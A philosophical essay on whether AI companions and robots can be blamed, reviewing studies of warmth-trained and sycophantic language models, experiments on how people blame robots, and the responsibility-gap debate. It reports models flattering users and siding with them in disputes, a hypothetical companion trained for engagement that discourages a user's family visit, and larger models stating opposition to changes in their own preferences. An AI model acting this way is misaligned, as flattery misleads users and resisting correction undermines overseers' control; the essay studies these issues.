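Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether developers can make a companion's manner friendlier without changing its judgment in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature* in April. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told a language model to rewrite them in a warmer style while preserving the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version.

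The warm models made more mistakes than the originals. Their error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks and models, the average increase was 7.43 points. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30.) The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad. It was 11 points when users stated a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and saying they thought it was London.

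The training process doesn't seem to be the cause. Ibrahim and colleagues gave three of the models the same kind of training with cold, direct replies, and these versions did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also performed normally on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on the knowledge test. Asking a model to be warm, instead of training it to be, had weaker and less consistent effects.

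These results bear on whether a companion responds to reasons. A user's sadness is a reason to answer gently, but it is not evidence that the earth is flat. The wrong kind of consideration affected the warm models' answers. The models may still have recognised the right answer and failed to give it, which in Fischer and Ravizza's terms would be a failure of reactivity rather than receptivity. Their normal scores on other tests are compatible with this but don't prove it, because those tests used different questions.

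The study also parallels the companion's case, since nobody had asked for false answers. But its questions had clear answers, while there may be no correct answer to whether a tired woman should visit her sister. Ibrahim and colleagues also note that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training.

### Flattering replies

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports that, on average, 11 models giving advice about personal life endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study included 2,000 cases from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

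The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical chatbot, over eight turns. Compared with those who talked to the critical chatbot, those who talked to the flattering one gave ratings about 25% higher for how right they had been, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship in other ways. The effects in the imagined disputes were larger.

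Participants also considered the flattering replies better and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the chatbot. Reward training could strengthen this kind of flattery if the score depended on users' ratings or the length of conversations.

Cheng and colleagues varied the tone and content of replies separately. The content influenced people's judgments, but a friendlier tone made no significant difference to how much the replies influenced them. This doesn't contradict Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that training a model to sound warm changes the content of its replies.

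The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as support. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. The experiments also measured participants' intentions just after they read or chatted, not whether they later reconciled with anyone.

The woman was inclined to go on Saturday and the companion discouraged her, so its advice was not straightforward flattery. The study would apply more directly if she had quarrelled with her sister and asked the companion who was right. By taking her side, the companion could keep her at home without suggesting that she stay.

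### From a chatbot to a robot

None of these experiments used a physical robot. A robot may run a language model alongside other software that controls its movements or blocks some of its replies, so a preference found in the model might never affect what the robot does. A body could also make matters worse. Ibrahim and colleagues' users typed that they were sad, but a robot might interpret every tired voice as sad and pass that on to the model.

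A fixed role leaves a machine fewer choices. If the hotel gave its receptionist a language model but kept the rule about the last room, the model's preferences would affect only how it refused the man. A companion's role leaves it far more freedom.

Memory is probably the most important difference, because the experiments used single questions or fairly short conversations. Notes about an owner's life could make a companion's advice more consistent, but they could also preserve its mistakes and help it persuade her. The companion would also have to infer from the notes what she wants. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to judge what people would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. If someone would pay $200 for one flight and $150 for another, swapping the second for the first should be worth $50 to her. The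 models' estimates showed large and persistent inconsistencies of this kind.

### Which conditions present machines meet

The more capable language models appear to meet a modest standard for having preferences. Their choices show lasting patterns, some of which hold when the model has to act on them. This supports attributing some of a companion's conduct to the companion itself, at least on theories in which the origin of its preferences doesn't matter.

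Present machines seem to respond to reasons only partly. Models take account of likely consequences, but the order of the options or a user's sadness can also affect their answers. The companion might still respond well enough for Fischer and Ravizza, who require only a little reactivity. But their theory also requires that the same internal process be at work when a model gives good advice and when it gives bad advice, and no one has shown this.

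The models that Cheng and colleagues tested do not seem to meet Gogoshin's condition of reliable good conduct, at least when they advise people about disputes. Answerability also seems mostly unmet, because models report their own states unreliably.

Mazeika and colleagues provide a little evidence about Frankfurt's condition. They asked models about futures in which the models' own preferences had reversed, and larger models were more opposed to such changes, especially changes to their stronger preferences. This resembles a desire to keep one's desires, but the models only stated a preference, and a model could oppose a change without having reflected on whether its present values are good. The experiments did not test whether any model can deliberately shed a basic preference that its training gave it, as some history-sensitive theories require, or whether any model feels anything.

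## Whom people blame when a robot does wrong

Someone who feels wronged by a robot will usually react without knowing whether it has stable preferences or responds to reasons. Psychologists have studied whom people blame in such cases, and how blame depends on the robot's appearance, how independent it seems and how much of a mind people think it has. Their findings describe people's beliefs about robots, which may be mistaken. The findings still matter to philosophers such as Gogoshin, who base their views on how people actually praise and blame.

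### How researchers measure blame

In a staged encounter, a robot does something to participants, such as withholding a prize, and researchers interview them afterwards. The participants' annoyance is real, but the harm has to be small, and the sessions take so long that few people can take part.

Written scenarios are cheaper and make it easy to change one detail at a time. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which a human, a corporation or a robot decides to use a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Participants gave the robot some blame, but less than they gave the human or the corporation. The drawback of written scenarios is that people have to imagine both the robot and their own reaction to it.

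Both methods usually involve a rating scale, and a rating can be ambiguous. A participant who gives a robot 4 out of 7 for responsibility may mean that it caused the harm, that it ought to apologise or that it deserves punishment. Some participants may also think the question makes no sense. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (Gall and Stanton, 2024) reviews a study about a decision to launch or cancel a military strike, in which 72% of participants were comfortable making moral judgments about an AI that made the decision, but only 51% were comfortable blaming an autonomous drone.

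Many researchers also measure mind perception, the degree to which people see a thing as having a mind. Ladak and colleagues trace the usual approach to a survey in which Gray and colleagues asked people about 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God. The answers varied along two dimensions, which psychologists call agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to sense and feel). Participants rated a social robot's agency between that of a young chimpanzee and that of a five-year-old child, and its experience roughly level with a dead person's. These scores measure how a thing seems to people, so a robot with a high agency score need not be an agent in any of the senses philosophers dispute.

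### Robovie and the twenty-dollar prize

*Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) describes the best-known staged encounter, in which the robot Robovie cheated 40 undergraduates out of a prize. Kahn and colleagues had also staged an encounter in which children and adolescents saw Robovie protest about the closet.

Each student spent 15 minutes with Robovie, which a hidden operator controlled. It introduced itself, talked about bonsai trees and made small jokes. Ackerman's *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* reports that it told one student it would wear the same shoes if it had feet, and the student replied that it might get feet soon. Robovie then ran a scavenger hunt with a $20 prize for finding seven items within two minutes. The researchers made the hunt easy enough for everyone to find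 more than seven, but Robovie always said the student had found only five. No experimenter was in the room. When students objected, Robovie insisted it was right, telling one that it never made mistakes like that. Some accused it of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012).

A 50-minute interview followed. *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) lists the questions, which included separate 1-to-7 scales for how responsible and how accountable Robovie was. The interviewers asked the same about a human who did what Robovie had done, and about a vending machine that failed to give change. Of the 40 students, 26 (65%) held Robovie accountable to some degree. They held it less accountable than the human but more accountable than the vending machine.

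With so few participants, the true share among similar students could plausibly be anywhere from half to nearly four-fifths. The 65% also includes anyone who attributed even a little accountability. Besides looking different from Robovie, the vending machine only kept some change, while Robovie insisted on something the student knew was false, which would be annoying from any machine that could talk.

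Ackerman reports that about three-quarters of the students thought Robovie could be forgiven. Fewer held it accountable, so some apparently thought they could forgive it for something it was not accountable for. One student's comparison in the manual may explain this: when a dog gets mud on the furniture, its owner forgives it by saying that it is just a dog. This sounds more like exempting Robovie from blame than forgiving it.

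The students did not know that the researchers had planned the false verdict, or that a person in a nearby office made Robovie deliver it. The rating scales did not cover Robovie's operator or programmers, so the results don't show how the students would have divided the blame if they had known.

The hotel's robot receptionist similarly withholds something from the man by making a false statement. But the students knew how many items they had found, while the man does not know about the empty room and has no reason to accuse the robot of anything until someone tells him.

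### Autonomy and credit

According to Neuroscience News' *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame*, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues expect people to hold a machine responsible more readily if it seems to have certain capacities, including autonomy. Kim and Hinds tested a similar idea in 2006. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) reports that people in Kim and Hinds's study gave an autonomous robot more credit or blame for the outcome of a task than a less autonomous one, even when its autonomous behaviour had not directly contributed to the outcome. This is hard to justify, since a clerk who chooses her own route to work is no more to blame for a mistake at her desk.

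Gary (2014), in *Adults' Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness*, examined credit in four studies. In one, 80 adults watched a four-minute video of Robovie working on a design with a person. Half had read that Robovie was acting by itself, and half that someone was controlling it remotely. The first group saw more agency in Robovie and gave it more credit. Statistically, the difference in perceived agency accounted for the whole difference in credit. But participants rated both after watching the same video, so the study cannot show for certain that one rating led to the other.

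A further study with 240 adults varied separately whether Robovie's speech, movement and gaze were its own. Of the three, speech made the difference to perceived agency. If this is true in general, a companion chatbot could seem like an agent without having a body.

### A game with a robot partner

Kawai and colleagues looked for a direct connection between mind perception and responsibility. They analysed results from 48 Japanese adults in their twenties, who each played a ten-round game with a human, a small robot called Sota and a computer. In each round, the player and the partner separately chose to ask for more or to give way. If only one asked for more, that one received 100 yen and the other received 20. If both asked for more, each lost 10 yen, and if both gave way, neither received anything.

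The researchers falsely told participants that earlier players had averaged 500 yen, and every participant earned less than that. For every participant, the partner asked for more in six rounds and gave way in four, in random order. A participant who asked for more in every round would have earned 4 × 100 − 6 × 10 = 340 yen. Someone who correctly guessed all ten of the partner's choices could have earned 4 × 100 + 6 × 20 = 520 yen, but a single wrong guess would have brought the total below 500.

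Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how responsible their partner and they themselves were for the shortfall. After playing with Sota, they gave the robot an average of 3.0 and themselves 4.3. The human partner received 3.4 and the computer 3.1, but the differences among the three partners were not statistically significant.

For each participant, Kawai and colleagues subtracted the rating for self from the rating for the partner. This relative score tended to be lower the more agency participants saw in Sota after the game (r = −0.43, or about 18% of the variation) and higher the more experience they saw in it (r = 0.34, or about 12%). Kawai and colleagues suggest that people doubted an intelligent robot had caused the failure, but thought a robot with feelings had been selfish on purpose.

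Other explanations are possible. A participant who gave Sota 2 and herself 4 has the same relative score as one who gave Sota 5 and herself 7, although the second blames the robot much more. A low score may therefore reflect self-blame rather than leniency towards the robot. The order of the judgments is also unclear. Ratings of Sota's mind made before the game did not predict responsibility, so participants who blamed it for their losses may have thought less of its intelligence as a result. The researchers also asked only about the two players, although they themselves had set a target that was almost impossible to reach.

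Kawai and colleagues note that Japanese people tend to attribute failures to themselves, so players elsewhere might blame the robot more. Still, the game resembles the woman's Saturday because in both it is unclear who caused the outcome. The companion only made a suggestion, and she decided to stay at home. If she reasons as the players may have, the more sensible her companion seems, the more likely she is to blame herself.

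### Attitudes and intentions

When people explain what someone else did, they tend to put too much weight on character and too little on circumstances. The correspondence bias is a closely related tendency to infer people's attitudes from their behaviour even when someone else required that behaviour. *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* (Edwards and Edwards, 2022) tested whether the bias extends to robots. Its 231 American participants watched a one-minute speech for or against legalising medical marijuana, given by either a person or a humanoid robot called Pepper. Some read that the speaker had chosen the position, and others read that someone had assigned it. All the participants supported legalisation, so the speech against it was the unpopular one.

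Participants rated what the speaker truly believed, from 1 (opposes legalisation) to 7 (supports it). The human's average was 5.52 after the speech in favour and 3.89 after the speech against, a gap of 1.63. The robot Pepper's averages were 5.78 and 2.56, a gap of 3.22. The gap was about twice as large for the robot as for the human. Whether the speaker had chosen the position made no significant difference to this gap.

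However, when Pepper gave the unpopular speech, people rated it higher on qualities such as likeability and trustworthiness if someone had assigned the position (4.71 out of 7) than if Pepper had supposedly chosen it (3.91). The human speaker's ratings showed no comparable difference.

Edwards and Edwards doubt that participants were just making the usual mistake more strongly. A person can say one thing and privately believe another, but people may think a robot has no attitudes beyond its programming. Similarly, someone who knows about the hotel's rule could say that the receptionist prefers members and mean only that it treats them better. So although people explained Pepper's behaviour by its attitudes more readily than the human's, this is weak evidence that they would blame Pepper more, and the study did not ask about blame.

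Maier, Leonhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*, tested whether learning about a robot's conduct changes what people see in its face. Sixty participants looked at photographs of 36 existing humanoid robots with roughly neutral expressions and heard an invented story about each. For instance, one robot reported children to the secret police, and another taught social skills to autistic people. After hearing that a robot had behaved badly, participants saw its face as more negative.

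In a second experiment, the researchers recorded the brain activity of 30 people, who also rated the robots' behaviour from −50 (mechanistic) to 50 (intentional). The average rating was −7, slightly on the mechanistic side. Robots with bad stories scored about 10 points higher than those with neutral ones, while good stories made no significant difference. Bad stories also strengthened a brain response linked to face perception, which occurs within about 130 to 180 milliseconds. They did not change a slightly later response that reflects fast emotional reactions to human faces.

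The participants seem to have seen bad intentions in the robots without reacting as emotionally as they would to people. If blame involves resentment, as Strawson thought, their reaction may be less than full blame. The second experiment excluded five people who strongly doubted the stories, so its results apply to people who mostly believed them.

### Chatbots, robots and self-driving cars

Most experiments use one or two machines, but Ladak and colleagues asked 975 adults in the United States about 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including animals, objects and a corporation. Each participant rated 13 of the 26, chosen at random, on a scale from 0 to 100.

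People thought ChatGPT was about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. A Tesla Full Self-Driving car had the highest score for moral agency of any AI system, close to a chimpanzee's and below that of a corporation or an adult human. Cicero, a program that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, had the highest score of any AI system for planning and self-control, but a relatively low one for moral agency. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, had the lowest score for moral agency.

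The wording of the questions may partly explain the car's position. Ladak and colleagues measured moral agency by averaging answers to two questions, one about how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person and one about how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. When people answered the first question, they may have been thinking that a car can easily kill someone and a program that plays board games cannot. A score close to a chimpanzee's also does not show that people consider the car blameworthy, since few people blame chimpanzees as they blame each other.

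The survey included a modern chatbot, but the machines in the experiments were much more limited than a current AI companion. Robovie needed an operator to hold its 2012 conversations. In the study published in 2023, Sota nodded, greeted the player and moved its neck a little during the game. In the study published in 2022, Pepper recited a script. Participants in the study by Maier and colleagues saw only photographs. People might respond differently to a machine that has talked with them every evening for a year.

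### Why the results conflict

Kim and Hinds found that people blamed a robot more when it was autonomous, while Kawai and colleagues found that perceived agency was associated with less responsibility. Both results could be right, because people expect more of someone capable when they know who caused a failure, but may suspect whoever seems least capable when they don't. An experienced surgeon gets more blame than a student for an obvious blunder, but if an operation goes wrong and nobody knows why, people may suspect the student first.

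How much people seem to blame robots also depends on the comparison. Kahn and colleagues found that Robovie got more blame than a vending machine but less than a human, which could support the claim that people blame robots or the claim that they excuse them. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) describes an experiment by Furlough and colleagues in which blame depended on how the researchers presented the robot. Participants blamed a robot presented as non-autonomous about as much as environmental factors, but blamed one presented as autonomous almost as much as a human.

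People may also expect different decisions from humans and machines. In the military study that Gall and Stanton review, participants blamed a human drone pilot much more for cancelling a strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either decision. The researchers suggested that people are less likely to think of a machine as part of a social structure. A human pilot who cancels a strike may seem to let down commanders and comrades. An experiment that included only one of these decisions could therefore have misrepresented how people compare humans and machines.

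A machine's role can also affect how much people blame it. Gall and Stanton report that in earlier experiments people blamed robots more when the robots were their supervisors than when they were peers or subordinates. In their own experiment, 31 people guided aircraft to safety with the help of AI teammates of different military ranks. When the teammate looked human and had a low rank, participants accepted more of the blame for failures. But Kawai and colleagues report that Hinds and colleagues had found that people blamed a humanlike robot more than a machinelike one. The effect of a human appearance may depend on whether people see a helpful colleague or someone who should have known better. Gall and Stanton's teammates were also only pictures on a screen, which participants could not see while guiding the aircraft.

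### Dividing blame between machines and people

Whether blaming a machine reduces blame for its makers depends partly on how researchers ask. Suppose guests rate how much they blame a robot receptionist and the hotel, each on a scale from 0 to 100. One group gives the robot 30 and the hotel 90. A second group, which has read that the robot is highly intelligent, gives it 50 and the hotel 90. If the researchers had instead asked guests to divide 100% of the blame between the two, and each group had kept the same proportions, the hotel's share would have fallen from 75% to about 64%. The robot would then seem to have taken some of the hotel's blame, even though both groups blamed the hotel equally when they rated it separately.

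In a study of car crashes that Gall and Stanton describe, people judged a crash more harshly when automation caused it than when a human caused an equally severe one. They attributed more blame to both the automation and its designers, and thought the victims deserved more compensation. This suggests that people can blame a machine more without blaming its makers less. But Gall and Stanton also cite a study in which participants judged an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe accident.

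The crash study also compared automation with a human driver. To test whether seeing a machine as an agent protects its makers, researchers would need to vary only how much like an agent it seemed, keeping its behaviour and its makers' decisions the same. For example, they could describe the companion to some people as a program that produces text and to others as a friend with a mind of her own, then ask both groups how much they blamed the manufacturer. Ladak and colleagues warn that developers may escape responsibility when people see a chatbot or self-driving car as a moral agent. Their survey measured how people saw the machines but not how they judged the developers, so it better supports the claim that people see these machines as moral agents than the claim that developers escape responsibility as a result.

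There is more evidence about users. In one experiment that Gall and Stanton review, people worked on a task with a robot called Nao. When they failed, they held themselves more responsible if Nao was a subordinate or a peer, but held Nao more responsible if it was their supervisor. Users might therefore blame a companion more for the lost Saturday if it presented itself as a health coach than if it presented itself as a friend, even if it gave the same advice.

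### Wanting to punish a machine

*Should Robots Have Standing?* (Gerdes, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, 2022) summarises a survey by Lima and colleagues, which found that people want to punish automated agents for wrongdoing but think it impracticable to punish a robot or AI that has no conscious experience. This fits Sparrow's claim that punishment must make the wrongdoer suffer. The wish to punish a machine need not be confused, however. A widow may want her husband's killer to face trial even though she knows the killer is dead and a trial is impossible.

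Gary found a similar tension. In her fourth study, 48 adults watched Robovie work with a person and then answered questions about fairness. Participants said that Robovie could be in an unfair situation but could not experience unfairness. These answers may have been consistent, since a person can be treated unfairly without finding out. Or participants may have switched between thinking of Robovie as a character and as a machine, as Clark and Fischer think people do. Participants who did this might want to change one of their answers if they saw both together.

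### What the positions predict

Most of the philosophical positions are about who is actually responsible, so people's opinions cannot directly confirm or refute them. But each position sets a standard for responsibility, and the experiments can show whether ordinary people use it.

Most of the students held Robovie accountable, which they would not have done if they shared Johnson's or Bryson's view. Bryson could say that this is the mistake she warns against. The results matter more for Clark and Fischer, because their theory is about what people think. It predicts that people will treat a robot as acting on someone else's authority. People were more lenient towards Pepper when someone had assigned it the unpopular speech, which fits this prediction well. They also believed that Pepper agreed with the assigned speech, which fits less well, although they made the same inference about the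 human speaker.

Ordinary blame does not seem to require the feelings that Véliz and Rodogno consider necessary. Ackerman reports that only about 30% of the students thought Robovie had emotions. Since 65% held it accountable, at least 35% did so without believing it had emotions. About half thought it was conscious, so at least 15% held it accountable without believing it was. But people who thought Sota had more capacity for experience held it more responsible, and Lima and colleagues' respondents thought the lack of consciousness was an obstacle to punishment. People may want a wrongdoer to have feelings before they punish it but not before they blame it.

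The experiments provide less evidence about the dispute between Hakli and Mäkelä and the defenders of designed agents. The students presumably knew that engineers had built Robovie but still held it accountable, which suggests that they did not treat having a maker as a general excuse. But they may not have thought about where its values came from. Gary's participants gave Robovie less credit when they believed that someone was controlling it remotely, but controlling each of a robot's actions is different from having once chosen its values. A better test would be to describe two robots with the same values and abilities, one that got its values from its makers and one that developed them through experience, and ask participants how much each was to blame for the same act.

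Theories that base responsibility on an agent's abilities, such as Fischer and Ravizza's, suggest that people would blame machines more when they seem more capable. Gary's results on credit fit this, but Cicero's low score for moral agency does not. People evidently considered something besides planning and self-control, perhaps whether a machine ever deals with moral matters.

According to Gogoshin, a machine that constantly breaks moral rules is not responsible. Maier and colleagues' results suggest that people tend to disagree, since participants saw more intention in robots that did bad things than in robots with neutral tasks. Participants rated intention, not responsibility, but it would be strange for people to think that a robot that reports children to the secret police acts more deliberately than a warehouse robot but is less open to blame.

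### When a common judgment is wrong

Several of these judgments rest on errors. The students believed Robovie was speaking for itself. Maier and colleagues' participants saw hostility in neutral faces because of stories the researchers had invented. Kim and Hinds's participants apparently blamed a robot more because of a kind of autonomy that had not contributed to the result.

Blame can also reflect prejudice. Stedtler and Leventi cite a study by Mahmood and Huang in which men preferred apologetic voice assistants to have female rather than male voices, and interrupted assistants more often than women did. In another study they cite, men liked male robots that refused morally questionable commands, but not female robots that did the same. If the hotel gave its receptionist a woman's voice, some guests might blame it more for refusing them and expect more of an apology. Stedtler and Leventi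 argue that people often confuse moral norms with social ones. Their example is Huckleberry Finn, who has been taught that he should return his friend Jim to slavery but feels that it would be wrong. Their argument is conceptual and they ran no experiment, but the studies they cite give reason to doubt that people resent a robot only for what it did.

None of this is a problem for Véliz or for Hakli and Mäkelä, whose views allow that a whole society could be wrong about robots. Gogoshin and Coeckelbergh can't dismiss popular judgments as easily, but they could give more weight to the judgments people still make once they know the relevant facts.

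The Robovie interviews came close to testing this. The interviewers asked students whether they thought someone was controlling the robot from a computer, then told them that someone was. A student who then stopped blaming Robovie would have shown that, for her, blame required the robot to act by itself. The woman's companion has no hidden operator, so the closest equivalent would be to tell her that the manufacturer rewarded it for keeping owners talking. If she then transferred all her anger to the manufacturer, her considered judgment would support Bryson. If she was still angry with the companion as well, that would be some evidence that our practices allow us to blame a machine.

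## Does blaming the machine excuse its makers?

If the woman is still angry with her companion after learning how the manufacturer trained it, she may seem to have less reason to be angry with the manufacturer. Some philosophers fear that she cannot fittingly blame either of them. They call this a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and no one seems to be fittingly responsible for it.

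### How learning machines could leave a gap

Matthias began *The responsibility gap* (2004) with how people usually assign responsibility for machines. If someone burns down his house with an ordinary candle, he is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. For more complicated devices, the operator learns from a manual what to expect, which gives her control. If a NASA technician loses a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, nobody is at fault and society bears the cost.

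Machines that go on learning after their sale fit this scheme badly. Matthias imagines a robot dog that discovers it can save its battery by galloping, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer did not program it to gallop, and the parents did not tell it to. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
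2. When a machine keeps learning in use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. So it is unjust to hold them responsible for some of what such machines do.
4. People will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
5. So there is a responsibility gap, which traditional ways of assigning responsibility cannot close.

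The receptionist leaves no gap. Matthias holds that when a programmer writes out a machine's behaviour line by line, any error is the programmer's.

The companion comes closer, because no one could have predicted what it would say about this Saturday. But its manufacturer could have learned what it tends to do. Suppose 60,000 owners mention a planned visit each month, and the companion discourages two visits in three. The manufacturer can expect about 40,000 owners a month to hear that they seem tired, or something similar, even though it can't predict which ones.

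Matthias thinks such statistics don't help assign responsibility, because they don't guarantee that a machine will avoid errors. He seems to dismiss them too quickly. A baker who knows that one loaf in a thousand contains glass is to blame for selling the bread, even though he can't tell which customer will get hurt. In a footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings, but he calls this a different point. It may be the main point in the woman's case, since nobody warned her.

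Matthias also says that a system that learns by trial and error must make some errors, so its makers have to permit them. But the makers can often choose where those errors happen. The companion's manufacturer could have tested more replies on paid volunteers before selling the machine to people who live alone.

### The wish to punish someone

When a robot causes harm, the victim may go without compensation, or there may be no one to punish. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), argued that the first problem is fairly easy to solve, because legislators can make firms pay without proof of fault or set up an insurance fund. He thought the second was much harder.

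Danaher argues that when an agent causes harm, people look for a culprit who deserves to suffer. He cites evidence that every human society punishes, that people will punish rule-breakers even when doing so harms their own interests, and that they respond more to how blameworthy someone is than to whether the punishment will deter others. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will want to punish someone for it. But Danaher doubts that robots have the mental states that culpability requires, and Sparrow doubted that anyone could really punish a machine. The makers often won't be culpable enough either. Danaher holds that punishment is deserved only for intention, recklessness or gross negligence, and the makers of a learning machine may have shown none of these. Each member of a large team may also have had little influence on the robot they built.

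People will then want a punishment that no one deserves, which Danaher calls a retribution gap. He admits that strict believers in retribution have no complaint, since nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. But he worries that frustrated people may punish scapegoats or lose faith in the law. Companies might also design robots to look more human so that customers blame the robots instead. However, he thinks the gap could make people more willing to listen to opponents of retribution.

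*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) replies by trying to undermine the intuitions behind retribution by explaining where they come from. If this debunking argument succeeds, people have less reason to satisfy their wish for retribution. But they may go on having it, so Danaher's predictions about scapegoats could still come true.

By Danaher's standard, the gap in the companion's case may close over time, because the longer a company watches its machine run, the less it can claim to be surprised by what the machine does. The manufacturer may have been only careless when it first chose to reward long conversations. If its staff later learned about the cancelled visits and left the training unchanged, they were arguably reckless.

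### Responsibility without control

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts writers in this debate into three groups: those who doubt that there are any responsibility gaps, those who accept them without much concern, and those who are concerned. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* takes the first position, denying that technology creates such a gap.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) disputes the premise that people are responsible only for what they control. A man with epilepsy decides to drive, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car when it hit her, but he is responsible because he knew the risk when he chose to drive. Similarly, an officer who arms a child soldier is responsible if the child kills civilians, even though the officer can't control the child in battle. The chapter concludes that the commander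 who deploys an autonomous weapon, or the person who sets off in a self-driving car, is responsible in the same way. It concedes that there may still be a responsibility gap when no one could have foreseen the harm.

The examples do show that someone can be responsible for an outcome he could no longer control when it happened. But the chapter calls the user the most obvious culprit, and that would be wrong in the case of the companion. The woman did not know how its manufacturer had trained it, and she was the one who lost her Saturday. The manufacturer is more like the driver with epilepsy, because it knew, or could have found out, what risk it was taking.

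Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2025), goes further and claims there is too much responsibility rather than too little. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. It would be callous of the driver to call it bad luck and say it had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he took every care and could not have stopped in time. On Kiener's account, someone who did nothing wrong is still answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

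When an autonomous lorry hits someone, many people may meet both conditions, including the engineers who wrote the software, the team that tested it and the person who was supposed to be monitoring the lorry. It is then hard to know how to hold so many people to account. The injured person might write to six of them and learn only a small part of what happened from each reply.

Shoemaker, unlike Kiener, denies that the lorry driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect any judgment of the driver's. One could also object that Kiener doesn't address Matthias's worry about holding people responsible unjustly, since it is hardly unjust to ask someone for an explanation. But Matthias did include being able to explain oneself among the meanings of "responsible". Kiener's argument closes the responsibility gap in that sense, though it leaves open whether anyone deserves blame.

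People can also accept responsibility in advance for things they will not control. Danaher discusses a proposal to treat the heads of robotics companies like military commanders, who answer for what their troops do. Managers who knew this rule beforehand could decide whether to accept it before releasing a robot, and they would have a reason to build in safeguards. Danaher has doubts because of the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although he allegedly had not known about them. Accepting responsibility may justify making someone pay or explain, but it can't make him deserve such a severe punishment.

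### Whether a gap would matter

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds that a responsibility gap might not be a serious problem even if it existed. Punishment helps prevent further harm, but engineers may be able to do that by fixing the machine. Punishment also affirms that the victim mattered, but people have other ways to do this, such as a funeral. *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025) objects to a similar view held by Peter Königs. It argues that a responsibility gap that leaves everyone unmoved makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one.

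This objection depends on the meaning of the words, and someone could avoid it by calling such a case an accident. A more practical difficulty is that someone must carry out the repairs and ceremonies. A manufacturer that retrained the companion and wrote to owners to apologize would be doing much of what a responsible company does.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that writers have defined responsibility gaps in different and defective ways, and proposes replacing the concept with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Separating knowledge from control is useful in the companion's case. If the manufacturer kept no records of how it set the reward, the woman might never identify the person who chose it. Better records would solve that problem, but they would not give anyone the power to stop a companion from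 discouraging visits.

### Sharing responsibility among people

The claim that a machine is responsible for what it did is easy to confuse with the claim that its makers are therefore less responsible. Cases involving only people show that the second does not follow from the first.

Suppose two assassins shoot the same man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither assassin's guilt excuses the other. Each is fully responsible, though neither is solely responsible. Kiener takes this example from the literature on causation and quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who wrote that responsibility is "not to be cut up, like a pie". A survey that makes people divide 100% of the blame prevents them from holding more than one party fully responsible.

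If it took both bullets to kill the man, each assassin only contributed to his death. Kiener thinks this may make each of them more or less responsible, depending on the theory of causation. If causing something means transferring energy, each assassin did less than in the first case, but if it means making a difference, each did more, because the man would have lived if either had not fired. In any case, each is answerable for the whole death, because a death can't be divided.

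Another agent's free choice doesn't necessarily reduce anyone else's blame either. If a woman hires a man to kill her husband, the fact that he could have refused doesn't excuse her. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife to a murderer has a good excuse if he had no reason to suspect the customer. But if the customer had announced his plans, the shopkeeper would share the blame, even though the customer's choice was just as free.

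A person can also be less to blame even when no one else is responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a soldier who tells a drone to fire at a terror suspect, but a manufacturing defect has led the drone to identify the wrong person. The soldier seems less responsible than if he had used a pistol, because he relied on false information. The drone doesn't have to be a moral agent for this to be true, since a faulty map could have the same effect.

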